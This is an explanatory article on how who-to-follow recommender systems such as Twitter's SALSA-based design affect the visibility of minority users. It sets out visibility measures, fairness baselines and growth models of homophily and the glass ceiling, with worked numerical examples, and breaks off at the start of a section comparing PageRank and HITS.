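# Who-to-follow recommendation systems and the visibility of minority users in social networks

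## How who-to-follow systems choose accounts and how unequal visibility is measured

An account recommender suggests accounts to follow or connect with on a social platform. X, formerly Twitter, labels its version "Who to Follow", and Facebook and LinkedIn have long offered "People You May Know". Suggestions appear beside the feed, on profile pages, in emails and during sign-up. Platforms calculate many of them using only the record of who already follows whom.

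Suggestions matter because followers determine much of a user's reach. *WTF* (2013), by Gupta, Goel and colleagues at Twitter, reports that the company's recommendation service created millions of connections a day. A system of that scale can shift attention between groups of people even if nobody intends it and the system holds no data on anyone's gender, ethnicity or age. Network scientists have therefore asked whether minority users get less visibility from such systems than their numbers, or their existing following, would warrant. Their results appear to conflict for two reasons. The same algorithm can under-recommend a minority in one network and over-recommend it in another, and different papers use "visibility" to mean different quantities.

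### A follow graph of seven accounts

A follow graph represents each account as a node and each follow as an arrow from the follower to the followed account. On Twitter, a user can follow someone who doesn't follow back, whereas a Facebook friendship requires both people's consent. For that reason, Gupta and colleagues thought "interest graph" was a better name for Twitter's network than "social graph". In their example, John follows Mary because he is interested in big data and she is an expert on it.

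In an example network of seven accounts, U follows A, B and C. A follows P and Q, B follows only P, and C follows P and R. P, Q and R follow nobody. Each of these eight follows can be drawn as an arrow from the follower to the account followed. The number of arrows pointing at an account is its follower count, or in-degree: three for P, none for U and one for each of the others. C and R belong to the smaller group, the minority, and the other five accounts belong to the larger group, the majority.

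Homophily is a group's tendency to follow its own members more than chance would produce, and heterophily is the opposite tendency. The literature measures homophily on two scales, and confusing them would lead a reader to misread most of the results. *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the share of a group's follows that stay inside the group minus the share expected at random, so zero is neutral. In the small network, the minority's two follows both come from C, and one goes to the minority account R, so the in-group share is 0.50. The minority makes up two sevenths of the accounts, or 0.29, so if that is what chance would give, its homophily is +0.21. The majority keeps five of its six follows inside the group, which gives 0.83 minus 0.71, or +0.12. Both groups are therefore mildly homophilic.

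*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) sets homophily on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, as an input to a program that generates artificial networks. A minority homophily of 0.8 means that a minority account gives weight 0.8 to each minority account it might follow and 0.2 to each majority account. The resulting share of in-group follows also depends on how many accounts of each kind there are. With a minority of 30% and equal average follower counts in the two groups, the minority accounts have a combined weight of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the majority accounts 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so about 63% of the minority's follows stay inside the group. That is +0.33 on the subtraction scale, where a value of 0.5 would mean a very strong preference for the in-group rather than neutrality.

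The other force that shapes these networks is preferential attachment, the tendency of new follows to go to accounts that already have many followers. Sociologists know it as the Matthew effect, or "the rich get richer". *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017) combined it with homophily in one model, and Ferrara and colleagues use a version for one-way follows. Once the program has picked an account to do the following, the chance that it follows a given other account is

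homophily weight × follower count, divided by the sum of the same product over all accounts.

Suppose a new majority account joins the seven and both groups have a homophily of 0.8. P belongs to the majority and has three followers, so its product is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Q, A and B get 0.8 each, the minority accounts C and R get 0.2 each, and U gets zero because it has no followers. The total is 5.2, so the newcomer has a 46% chance of following P and a 4% chance of following R. If the newcomer belongs to the minority instead, P's product falls to 0.6 and R's rises to 0.8, out of a total of 2.8. The newcomer is then more likely to follow R (29%) than P (21%), although P has three times as many followers. Whether R's group gains or loses over time depends on how many newcomers join each group and how strongly each group prefers its own members.

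All this happens without any recommender. An account recommender adds a feedback loop. It suggests accounts based on the follow graph, some users follow them, and the next suggestions are based on the changed graph.

### Twitter's first design, 2010 to 2013

The best-documented system is Twitter's Who to Follow, which three engineers began building in spring 2010 and the company launched that summer. Gupta and colleagues say the need for speed led to the unusual decision to hold the whole follow graph in a single server's memory. By August 2012, the graph had more than 20 billion follows among active users, and more than a thousand accounts had over a million followers.

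The decision limited what information the recommender could use. Memory was so tight that the engineers could not attach biographies to accounts or weights to follows; one 8-bit weight per follow would have raised memory use by 12.5% under a simple encoding. The system therefore relied almost entirely on who followed whom. Most of the research on minorities concerns this kind of system.

The calculation for one user starts with a random walk. The program begins at the user's account, moves to a randomly chosen account that the user follows, then to a randomly chosen account which that one follows, and so on. At each step there is a fixed chance that the walk returns to the user and starts again. The program counts how often it visits each account. These counts approximate personalised PageRank, which scores accounts by how often such a walk visits them. Bahmani, Chowdhury and Goel (2010)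 had analysed how efficiently such counting works on large, changing networks in *Fast Incremental and Personalized PageRank over Distributed Main Memory Databases*.

The list of scores π for a user satisfies π = (1 − α)e + απW. Here e puts all its weight on the user, W contains the probabilities of moving from each account to each other account, and α is the probability of following an arrow instead of restarting. Ferrara and colleagues set α to 0.85. The walk moves only from a follower to an account they follow, so it can never reach an account that nobody follows. It can reach an account that many of the user's contacts follow by many routes, so it visits that account often.

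The accounts with the highest counts, about 500 at Twitter, form the user's circle of trust. The program then builds a two-sided graph, with the members of the circle on the left and every account that any of them follows on the right. An account can appear on both sides.

A method called SALSA, which Ronny Lempel and Shlomo Moran developed for ranking web pages, then passes scores back and forth between the two sides. Every account divides its current score evenly among its links, first from left to right and then from right to left. In the small network, suppose U's circle of trust is A, B and C, each with a score of 1/3. A follows P and Q, so each receives 1/6 from A. B follows only P, so P receives the full 1/3. C follows P and R, so each receives 1/6 from C. After this round, P has 1/6 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 2/3, while Q and R have 1/6 each. P ranks first among U's suggestions, and Q and R tie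 for second.

| Circle member | Starting score | To P | To Q | To R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | – |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | – | – |
| C | 1/3 | 1/6 | – | 1/6 |
| Total received | | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

On the way back, P splits its 2/3 among its three followers in the circle, Q returns its 1/6 to A, and R returns its 1/6 to C. A and C now hold 7/18 each and B holds 4/18. Another pass to the right gives P 11/18 and Q and R 7/36 each. If the rounds continue, the scores settle at 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which is each account's share of the circle's five follows. On any connected two-sided graph, SALSA's right-hand scores eventually become proportional to each account's number of followers on the left. Twitter ran "multiple iterations", so its rankings should have come close to a popularity count inside the circle, with personalization coming mostly from the choice of who was in the circle.

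A minority account's chance of being recommended therefore depends heavily on who is in other people's circles. R reached U's list only because C, the one minority member of the circle, follows it. If U stopped following C, R would drop out of the calculation, while P would lose only one of its three supporters.

The program ranks the right-hand accounts to suggest people the user may be interested in, and the left-hand accounts to measure who is similar to the user. Gupta and colleagues admit that it is hard to be certain why the method worked well. Their explanation is that it copies the problem's circularity, since a user tends to follow the accounts that similar users follow, and similar users are those who follow the same accounts.

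"WTF: The Who to Follow Service at Twitter" reports that Twitter judged its algorithms chiefly by live experiments on small fractions of traffic. The simplest metric was the follow-through rate, the number of follows a set of suggestions generated divided by the number of times users saw them. Because this rate did not capture the quality of a suggestion, Twitter also measured how much users later engaged with the accounts they had accepted. Neither metric separates the recommended accounts by group, so a visibility gap between groups could grow or shrink without changing either one.

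This algorithm was the best-known component of Twitter's "Who to Follow", but users' suggestions also came from other methods. The standard production version blended the results of about 20 algorithms, and new users, who follow too few accounts for a useful walk, received suggestions from a separate set of real-time methods. Academic tests of "Who to Follow" cover only the best-known component, and researchers have had to scale it down. Ferrara and colleagues use a circle of 10 accounts in networks of 1,000, while Twitter used about 500 in a network of some 200 million.

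By 2013 the engineers were building a two-stage replacement. The first stage would generate candidate accounts, possibly with the SALSA method, and the second would use a statistical model to rescore them by their probability of success. The new system would draw on profile information, retweets, favourites and mentions as well as follows.

### Other ways of computing suggestions

The simplest alternative is friend-of-friend recommendation, which suggests accounts two steps away from the user and ranks them by the number of paths to each. In the small network, three paths lead from U to P, one to Q and one to R. SALSA ranks the accounts in the same order, and its scores settle to the same proportions. Twitter's engineers tested a version of this method called "most common neighbors".

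Adamic–Adar, named after Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar, refines the count by weighting each shared contact by one divided by the logarithm of that contact's number of links. A shared contact with 10 links contributes 1/ln 10, about 0.43, and one with 10,000 links contributes about 0.11. The rationale is that sharing a contact who has few links is stronger evidence of affinity than sharing one who has many. The discount applies to the shared contact, not the suggested account, so a very popular account can still rank first.

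Some methods compare follow lists. One, which Ferrara and colleagues call common-followed, suggests accounts that follow many of the same accounts as the user. If A, B and C all follow P, A would receive B and C as suggestions. An account can be suggested even if it has no followers, which makes the method behave quite differently from the random walks.

Collaborative filtering, a method borrowed from film and product recommendation, treats the follow graph as a table with a row for every user, a column for every account, and a mark wherever the user follows the account. A common version, alternating least squares (ALS), assigns each row and column a short list of numbers and adjusts them until multiplying a row's list with a column's list roughly reproduces the marks. Adjusting both at once is hard, so the program holds the column numbers fixed while it solves for the rows, then holds the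 rows fixed while it solves for the columns, and repeats. The system then suggests accounts whose empty cells in the user's row have high predicted values. If an account has very few followers, the program has little data from which to learn that account's numbers.

Node2vec also turns accounts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, but learns them from random walks. Accounts that tend to turn up near each other on the walks receive similar embeddings. Ferrara and colleagues ran 200 walks of 10 steps from each account, gave each account an embedding of 64 numbers, and recommended to each user the account whose embedding pointed in the direction most similar to the user's own. Having many followers does not by itself make an account's embedding similar to a given user's.

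The five algorithms in the study are personalised PageRank, the Twitter method, two-step paths, common-followed and node2vec. None of them receives any information about group membership, so any visibility gap in their output must come from the structure of the network and how each algorithm uses it.

### What platforms disclose now

X's present system differs greatly from the 2010 design but recognisably follows the two-stage plan of 2013. According to X's help page *Account Recommendations*, the system first generates candidates from various signals. It then samples from each source of candidates according to that source's past performance, blends the samples and filters out accounts based on quality and "health". Finally, it ranks the remaining accounts by how likely the viewer is to follow them and engage with them positively.

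A table on the page lists the signals X uses to generate candidates, including language, country, uploaded phone and email contacts, likes, reposts, mentions, profile views and clicks on posts. It lists follows and unfollows only as ranking signals, although elsewhere the page gives "who you follow" as one basis for suggestions. The table does not list gender, ethnicity or age, but language, location and address books can still act as proxies for some of these attributes because people's contacts and languages differ systematically by group. X does not state how much weight each signal has. Users in the European Union can ask for suggestions without personalisation.

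The source code that Twitter partly released in 2023 gives only limited information about how it chooses accounts to recommend. X's description of the repository lists a "follow-recommendation-service" that supplies both accounts to follow and posts from those accounts. It lists the service as one source of material for the main feed, and the repository covers only two products, that feed and recommended notifications. Twitter's own post about the release also discusses Real Graph, the project from the 2013 paper, which is now a model that predicts how likely two users are to interact. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, judged the release authentic but "highly redacted" and incomplete.

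The 2026 releases concern a rebuilt feed. X published the first on 20 January, and the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported that Elon Musk, the company's owner, had promised a new one every four weeks. In its notes to the 15 May release, X (2026) states that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and that a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now predicts what each user will do with each post. X lists "Who to follow" there as a newly added source of material for the feed but does not explain in the notes how it picks the accounts. The actions the model predicts include following a post's author, so the feed itself now works partly as a channel for new follows.

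In August, X published more of its ranking code, along with the filters for problematic content, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* for the German technology site ComputerBase. It also gave users who had posted at least 10 times in the past month a file showing how the ranking system had affected their posts and account. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about how X orders posts. The undated help page is still more informative than the code notes about how X chooses accounts to suggest, but it has no figures that could be used to calculate a group's share of suggestions.

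Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, gives a reason for each account it suggests, according to the *Suggestion* page of its developer documentation. In the page's example, the reason is "staff". From this label, a user can learn why an account appeared but not which accounts the system passed over.

Researchers studying minorities have therefore continued to test published algorithms of the older type. Their findings show how a follow graph can produce unequal visibility and are relevant to methods that platforms may still use as part of their systems, but they do not measure visibility on X in 2026.

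### Four quantities under one name

The most direct measure is recommendation share, the fraction of all recommendations that name a member of the minority. If a system makes 10 recommendations to each of 1,000 users and 2,000 of those 10,000 recommendations name minority accounts, the recommendation share is 20%.

Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities*, build on it. Their measure, disparate visibility, is the minority's recommendation share divided by its share of the population, minus the same ratio for the majority. With r for the minority's recommendation share and f for its population share,

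disparate visibility = r/f − (1 − r)/(1 − f) = (r − f) / (f(1 − f)).

A score of zero means each group appears in proportion to its size. The minority is over-represented when the score is positive and under-represented when it is negative. Suppose women are 39% of a network and the score is −0.291. Multiplying the score by 0.39 × 0.61 gives −0.069, so women receive about 32% of the recommendations, 6.9 percentage points below their share of the network.

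The right-hand form of the equation shows why scores from networks with different minority sizes should be compared carefully. In a network with a 10% minority, a score of −0.291 corresponds to a shortfall of only 2.6 percentage points, because 0.1 × 0.9 is much smaller than 0.39 × 0.61. But relative to its size, the smaller minority loses more, getting 26% fewer recommendations than it would at parity, compared with 18% fewer for the women in the first example. The scale is also asymmetric. For a 39% minority, it runs from −1.64, when the minority gets no recommendations, to +2.56, when it gets all of them.

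Recommendation share also depends on how long the lists are. If U receives one suggestion, it is P, and the minority's share is zero. If U receives three, they are P, Q and R, and the minority's share is one third, slightly above its two sevenths of the population. Disparate visibility rises from −1.4 to +0.23 with no change in the algorithm or the network. A real study pools the lists of thousands of users, which smooths out such jumps, but the choice of list length can still affect the result. Users also pay more attention to the top of a list than to the bottom, which a plain count of names doesn't reflect.

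Ferrara and colleagues use "visibility" for a different measure. They compute general PageRank, in which the walk does not restart at any particular user, for every account. They then calculate the minority's share of the highest-scoring 10% of accounts, or top-rank share. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats their analysis with the same cut-off. Top-rank share describes standing in the whole network after people have acted on the suggestions, and it is sensitive only to changes at the top. A recommender could send many new followers to minority accounts in the middle of the ranking without moving any of them into the top 10%, and this would show up in recommendation share but not in top-rank share.

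Another measure of visibility is the average follower count of each group. *Minorities in networks and algorithms* (2022) uses average group degree, the mean number of links, as its proxy for visibility. In the small network, the minority averages one follower and the majority 1.2. The majority's lead comes entirely from P, since its other accounts average only 0.75. An average is easy to handle mathematically, but a few celebrities can raise it well above the follower count of most members.

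All of these quantities compare groups. The Gini coefficient measures inequality between individuals, from 0, when every account has the same number of followers, to 1, when a single account has them all. To calculate it, one sorts the n accounts from fewest to most followers, multiplies each account's count by (2i − n − 1), where i is its place in the order, adds up the results, and divides by n times the total number of follows. The seven accounts have 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3 followers. The weighted sum is 18, the divisor is 7 × 8 = 56, and the coefficient is 0.32. (In a network this small the maximum is 6/7; it approaches 1 as networks grow.)

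The Gini coefficient is calculated without group labels, so moving P into the minority would reverse the group averages but leave the coefficient at 0.32. A recommender that spreads followers more evenly among individuals may still leave minority users with fewer followers on average, and one that raises the minority's average may do so by giving many followers to only two or three of its members. Papers that report a fall in the Gini coefficient therefore provide evidence about popularity bias, but they need a separate measure to compare groups.

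### The baseline decides the verdict

Studies measure visibility gaps between groups against three baselines. The first is population share, under which a group that makes up 30% of the accounts would receive 30% of the visibility. Researchers call this statistical parity, and the disparate visibility measure incorporates it. For the second, researchers compare accounts with equal follower counts, checking, for example, whether a minority account with 50 followers gets as many recommendations as a majority account with 50. The third is the group's own visibility before the recommendations began, which isolates the change the recommender causes.

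These can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 accounts, 300 belong to a minority. Those 300 receive 20% of all follows, and 12 of them are among the 100 most-followed accounts. Three simple recommenders compare as follows if users of both groups accept suggestions equally often.

| Rule for recommending | Minority's recommendation share | Against population share (30%) | Accounts with equal follower counts | Against earlier share of follows (20%) |
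|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to follower count | 20% | Under-recommended | Treated alike | No change |
| Only the 100 most-followed, equally often | 12% | Under-recommended | Treated alike | Loses ground |
| 30% of suggestions reserved for the minority | 30% | At parity | Minority accounts favoured on average | Gains ground |

A recommender that suggests accounts in proportion to their follower counts passes two of the tests but fails the third, with a disparate visibility of −0.48. The rule that considers only the top 100 accounts by followers treats any two accounts with the same follower count alike, but it still erodes the minority's position because few minority accounts have enough followers to qualify. Reserving 30% of suggestions for minority accounts achieves statistical parity, but it also gives them about 1.7 times as many suggestions per existing follower as majority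 accounts, which a critic could call bias against the majority.

Choosing between population share and equal follower counts as the basis for comparison is partly a moral decision. Population share fits the view that groups deserve attention in proportion to their numbers, whatever the history of the network. Comparing users with equal follower counts assumes that existing popularity is a legitimate reason for more popularity. That assumption is fair where follower counts reflect what people want to read, but weak where they partly result from earlier recommendations. There is reason to think they often do. Ferrara and colleagues cite a study of Twitter in which the most popular users gained substantially more than average from the suggestions. On such a platform, giving equal treatment to users with equal follower counts can preserve an old disadvantage indefinitely.

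Comparing a minority's visibility with its earlier level shows only what the recommender changed, and is the natural choice for simulations that follow a network over time. Ferrara and colleagues report both this change and the initial distance from parity, and readers need both. If a 30% minority held 45% of the top ranks before the recommendations and 38% after, it has lost seven percentage points of visibility but is still over-represented by eight. If the same minority held only 10% of the top ranks and the recommender changed nothing, the measured change would be zero, but the minority would still be under-represented by 20 points.

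### Numerical and social minorities

In nearly all of this research, "minority" means only the smaller of two groups in the data. In their 2020 paper, Fabbri and colleagues analysed real networks with groups defined by gender or age. On a platform where women outnumber men, men are the minority in the formulas, and a negative score means that men appear too rarely.

Social disadvantage is separate from group size. Women may be half or more of a platform's users and still face obstacles to being heard, while executives on a professional network may be few and have no such trouble. A mathematical result about small groups applies to a disadvantaged group only to the extent that the group is small and its members follow others and gain followers as the model assumes. A recommender can also harm a disadvantaged majority while scoring well on every measure of minority visibility.

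Dividing users into two groups is a simplification. Ferrara and colleagues give black and white, or male and non-male, as examples of their two categories, and leave multiple attributes per person for later work. People who belong to two small groups at once could be nearly absent from suggestions even when each group, measured separately, is close to parity.

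## What mathematical models predict

Mathematical models can separate the effect of an algorithm from the effects of other differences between groups. In the models discussed here, minority accounts are as active and as worth following as majority accounts, so any visibility gap must come from group sizes, people's preferences about whom to follow, or the recommender.

### Recommending accounts in proportion to their followers

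*The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) analyses a simplified version of friend-of-friend recommendation, in which a random walk takes two steps from the user and the system recommends the account where the walk ends. The walk rarely ends at someone the user already follows, because accounts two steps away usually far outnumber those one step away.

They ran this walk on a random network with fixed follower counts, known as the configuration model. Every account has a set number of followers and follows a set number of accounts, at least one. To build the network, one cuts each arrow in half, which leaves every account with an outgoing half for each follow and an incoming half for each follower, and then joins outgoing to incoming halves at random. If the network has E follows in total, the chance that user i receives account j as a recommendation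 is

(followers of j ÷ E) × (1 − ε), where ε = (followers of i ÷ accounts i follows) ÷ (E − 1).

Suppose there are a million follows and j has 500 followers. Then the first factor is 0.05%. If i has 1,000 followers and follows 100 accounts, ε is about 0.00001, so the second factor makes almost no difference. If 10,000 users each get one recommendation, j will be recommended about five times on average, and an account with 50 followers about 0.5 times.

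The proof relies on the halves being joined at random. Each outgoing half is equally likely to be joined to any incoming half, so the second step of the walk ends at a randomly chosen incoming half, and 500 of the million incoming halves belong to j. The correction ε is needed only because random joining can make a user follow itself, in which case the walk may take the same arrow twice.

Twitter's recommendations in one week of October 2015 came reasonably close to this pattern. Su and colleagues found that the number of recommendations per follower varied by at most a factor of two across accounts with anywhere from a handful of followers to more than 10 million. More popular accounts received fewer recommendations per follower, probably because Twitter deliberately marked down very popular accounts.

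The formula doesn't include group membership, so a minority that receives 12% of all follows gets about 12% of the recommendations, whether it makes up 5% or 30% of users.

Proportional recommendations can nevertheless change who gains followers. Su and colleagues also prove that if natural growth has diminishing returns, meaning that an account with twice as many followers gains less than twice as many new ones, a proportional recommender speeds up the growth of popular accounts by a larger percentage. Without recommendations, a moderately popular account might grow by 0.3% a day and a celebrity account by 0.1%, rates close to those on Twitter at the time. A recommender that adds 0.05 percentage points to both raises the first account's growth rate by a sixth and the celebrity's by half. A minority with few celebrities then gets a smaller share of new follows than it would without the recommender,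 even though the recommender treats equally popular accounts the same.

### What homophily adds

People choose whom to follow less randomly than in the configuration model. In a homophilic network, minority users make up an unusually large share of a minority account's followers. Followers who are widely followed themselves bring an account more recommendations, because the walk is more likely to reach them on its first step. If all users follow the same number of accounts, an account's expected number of recommendations is proportional to the sum of its followers' own follower counts, so two accounts with 50 followers each can be recommended at different rates.

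The following two-group calculation is an illustration, not a published result. The minority is a share s of all users. The majority sends a fraction a of its follows to the minority, and the minority sends a fraction b of its follows to the majority. All users follow equally many accounts, and all members of a group divide their follows in the same way. The walk starts at a random user, so it begins in the minority with probability s. After one step, the probability that it is in the minority is

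s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a,

which is also the minority's share of all follows. Putting this number in the place of s and applying the same rule again gives the minority's share of two-step recommendations. After t steps, the probability is

p + (1 − a − b)^t × (s − p), where p = a/(a + b).

The minority's share of the walk moves towards p, the share at which equal numbers of steps cross in each direction. After two steps, the minority is below its population share s exactly when p < s, or equivalently when (1 − s)a < sb. This means the minority is under-recommended exactly when fewer follows run from the majority to the minority than from the minority to the majority. The table gives three cases for a minority of 20%.

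| Majority's follows going to the minority (a) | Minority's follows going to the majority (b) | Minority's share of all follows | Minority's share of recommendations | Its share after a very long walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 14% | 11.3% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 39.2% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 39.2% | 50% |

With a at 5% and b at 50%, both groups prefer their own members. Of all follows in the network, 10% go from the minority to the majority and 4% from the majority to the minority. The minority receives a smaller share of follows than its share of the population, and an even smaller share of recommendations. A minority account receives about 22% fewer recommendations than a majority account with the same number of followers, whereas in the configuration model the two would receive the same number.

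The loss comes entirely from the suggestions shown to minority users. Majority users direct 5% of their follows to minority accounts, which make up 7.25% of the suggestions they see. For minority users, the share falls from 50% of follows to 27.5% of suggestions. The recommender therefore increases contact between the two groups but lowers the minority's overall visibility, so a platform that tracked only this contact would record an improvement.

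When 20% of each group's follows go to the other group, the majority follows minority accounts at the rate expected by chance, while the minority keeps 80% of its follows inside the group. The minority is therefore over-represented among follows, and even more so among recommendations.

When both fractions are 80%, majority users mostly follow minority accounts, as an audience might follow performers. The minority's share of recommendations is then nearly twice its share of the population but far below its 68% share of follows. An auditor would therefore report over-recommendation or under-recommendation depending on which of these two shares they used as the baseline.

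In all three cases, the second step repeats the first step's shift, multiplied by 1 − a − b. In the first case, the minority makes up 20% of users but receives 14% of follows, a drop of 6 points. The multiplier is 0.45, so the minority loses another 2.7 points in the second step. If a and b add up to 1, the two groups send the same fraction of their follows to the minority, the multiplier is zero, and recommendations match follower share, as in the theorem of Su and colleagues. If a and b add up to more than 1, the second step partly reverses the first.

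The prediction depends partly on the assumption that members of a group all follow others in the same way. The walk passes through well-followed accounts more often than others, so if the minority's most popular members mainly followed majority accounts, the minority would do worse than predicted from b.

### The glass ceiling as a mathematical property

Growth models explain how a follow graph can become lopsided. In *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, Avin, Mathieu and colleagues (2015) combined a minority, preferential attachment and homophily in one model. At each step, one account joins and belongs to the minority with probability r. It picks an existing account with probability proportional to that account's number of links. The two connect if they belong to the same group, and with probability ρ if they don't. If no link forms, the new account picks again until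 one does.

This ρ also measures homophily, but it falls as homophily rises, from 1 for no homophily to 0 for complete segregation. A ρ of 0.25 produces the same choices as a homophily of 0.8 on the 0-to-1 scale that Ferrara and colleagues use, because the ratio of the weights 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.25.

Avin and colleagues define several kinds of inequality, all for a network that grows without limit:

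- *Power inequality* exists when the minority's average number of links stays below the majority's by at least a fixed proportion.
- A *tail glass ceiling* exists when one can keep raising the threshold for being "well connected" as the network grows, so that the number of majority accounts above it still increases without limit while the ratio of minority to majority accounts above it falls to zero.
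- A *moment glass ceiling* compares the average squared number of links in the two groups. Squaring gives most of the weight to the best-connected accounts. If the minority's average divided by the majority's tends to zero, the ceiling is "strong".

Neither kind of glass ceiling implies the other. In everyday speech, a glass ceiling keeps qualified people from reaching the top. Here the term describes only a pattern of links, but it still fits because both groups have equal merit in the model.

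Avin and colleagues prove that their model produces a strong glass ceiling, and they use academic mentoring to explain how a mild, symmetric preference for one's own gender can cause it. Suppose students and professors of different genders are slightly less likely to pair up, and most students are men. A male professor loses some of the few female applicants, while a female professor loses some of the many male applicants, so she tends to start with fewer students. Later students prefer mentors who already have many students, which widens the gap. Stoica (2023) reports in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks* that women were 21% of the roughly 400,000 people in the mentoring data that Avin and colleagues took from the computer science database DBLP, and that female mentors had an average of 4.60 links, compared with 5.25 for male mentors.

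All three ingredients are necessary for the strong ceiling:

- If the groups are equal in size, the model treats them identically.
- If ρ is 1, newcomers ignore group membership.
- If ρ is 0, the network splits in two, and each half grows like an ordinary network with its own celebrities.
- Without preferential attachment, the minority can still average fewer links and thin out towards the top, but nobody collects enough links to drive the ratio of squared averages to zero.

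Complete segregation therefore removes the ceiling from the statistics, though a minority user in such a network is invisible to the majority.

Preferential attachment can arise even if nobody prefers popular accounts. *Random Friend Trees* (2024) describes networks in which each newcomer links to the node where a random walk ends. As the walk gets longer, the choice of node shifts from uniform towards preferential attachment. A recommender based on random walks could therefore create preferential attachment, one of the three ingredients.

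### How the size of the gap depends on homophily

Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, used nearly the same growth rule to calculate how large the disadvantage becomes. In their model, each newcomer can make several links. Their homophily parameter h uses the 0-to-1 scale, so unlike ρ it also covers heterophily. They derived equations for each group's growth and checked them against simulated networks of 5,000 accounts.

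If the minority makes up 20% of accounts, it holds half of all link ends at h = 0, where every link joins a minority account to a majority account. Its share falls to 20% at h = 0.5, where group membership plays no role, and drops below 20% when people prefer their own group (h > 0.5). Minority accounts gain links most slowly at around h = 0.8. Their growth then recovers, and the share returns to 20% at h = 1, where the groups separate completely.

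Karimi and colleagues attribute the turning point to competition for newcomers. In moderately homophilic networks, minority accounts rarely attract majority newcomers and also lose some minority newcomers to popular majority accounts. When homophily is extreme, minority newcomers ignore those popular accounts.

Solving the equations for a 20% minority at h = 0.8 shows that a moderate average gap in links widens as accounts age. The minority holds 16.2% of all link ends, but half of all link ends belong to newcomers making their own connections. Of the links that existing accounts receive, the minority gets only 12.4%. An account's number of links grows as a power of the network's size, with an exponent of 0.38 for minority accounts and 0.52 for majority accounts. When the network reaches 100 times its size at the time an account joined, a minority account has about 6 times its original links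 and a majority account about 11 times.

The difference increases among accounts with more links. In this example, the minority makes up 20% of all accounts, about 5% of those with at least ten times as many links as a newcomer starts with, and about 1% of those with at least a hundred times as many. These figures come from the averaged equations. A real network has few accounts with that many links, so its counts would fluctuate.

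The number of accounts with k links declines roughly as k to the power −3.6 in the minority and −2.9 in the majority, so a smaller share of minority accounts are highly connected. Because the two exponents fall on either side of −3, the average squared number of links stays finite in the minority but grows without limit in the majority as the network grows. This difference produces the strong ceiling described by Avin and colleagues.

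The growth model also produces values close to those in the first case of the two-group calculation. If each link counts as a follow by the newcomer, 4.6% of majority users' follows go to the minority and 56% of minority users' follows go to the majority. A two-step recommender on that network would give the minority about 9.5% of its recommendations.

In the preprint *Visibility of minorities in social networks*, Karimi and colleagues compared the predictions with data on real networks. In a highly homophilic citation network, papers from the smaller of two physics subfields were strongly under-represented among the best-connected papers. In a weakly homophilic co-authorship network of computer scientists, women's share of the best-connected scientists was close to their share of the network. These networks had no account recommender, so the comparison supports the growth rule but not any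 claim about recommendation algorithms.

Both growth models use two-way links, which suit Facebook friendships and LinkedIn contacts better than follows on X. Karimi and colleagues chose two-way links partly because they see many social ties as reciprocal. *A Directed, Bi-Populated Preferential Attachment Model* (2021) extends the analysis to one-way links and gives a procedure for checking whether a given set of parameters produces a glass ceiling. So a glass ceiling can also emerge in follow graphs, but only for some parameter values.

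### Adding a recommender to a growing network

*Algorithmic Glass Ceiling in Social Networks* (Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau, 2018) adds a recommender to the model of Avin and colleagues. In "organic" growth, without the recommender, a newcomer picks an account either uniformly at random or by copying a random account's link, which favours accounts with many links. The newcomer always accepts an account from its own group and accepts one from the other group with probability ρ.

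When the model includes a recommender, some new links form organically and the rest come from a two-step random walk. In Stoica's slides, *Inequality in graph algorithms* (2020), an existing user makes the recommended link, whereas in The Morning Paper's blog summary, *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), the newcomer makes it. The slides' version is closer to how platforms work, because the walk needs the user's existing contacts. In both versions, users always accept their own group and accept the other group with probability ρ, whether the contact is recommended or organic.

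The minority's share of links settles below its population share r even without recommendations, and the recommender lowers it further. The same happens at the top. If β stands for the exponent with which the number of accounts declines as their links increase, the theorem gives the order

β(minority, with recommender) > β(minority) > 3 > β(majority) > β(majority, with recommender).

The recommender makes highly connected accounts rarer in the minority and more common in the majority. This holds whenever the minority makes up less than half of the network and ρ is strictly between 0 and 1. If the groups are equal in size, or ρ is 0 or 1, the organic network has no gap between the exponents for the recommender to widen. The Morning Paper quotes the researchers' summary that the algorithms "do not create bias ex nihilo" but amplify existing bias.

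The theorem establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. The amount of amplification depends on r, ρ and the fraction of links that come from recommendations. *Algorithmic Fairness for Networked Algorithms* (Stoica, 2020) describes this dependence with a fixed-point equation. The theorem also describes the network after unlimited growth under unchanging rules, a state that a platform may never come near if it changes its algorithm every few months.

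The size of the recommender's effect also depends on what users do after rejecting a suggestion. In the two-group example, where the minority has 14% of follows and 11.3% of recommendations, suppose users accept a quarter of suggestions from the other group. If everyone considers only one suggestion, the minority receives 8.2% of the resulting follows, because minority users see mostly majority accounts and reject many of them. If everyone continues until they accept someone, as in the growth models, the minority receives 13.6%, just below its original 14%. Assuming that a link always forms therefore makes the recommender's effect look smaller than it would be if users ignored suggestions they did not like.

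### The same network under different ranking rules

*Fairness Rising from the Ranks* (Stoica, Litvak and Chaintreau, 2024) compares two alternatives to two-step random walks, PageRank and HITS. Jon Kleinberg developed HITS for web pages, and it is closely related to the SALSA method in Twitter's original system. Under HITS, an account scores highly if its followers also follow other high-scoring accounts. HITS passes an account's full score along each link, whereas SALSA divides the score among the links.

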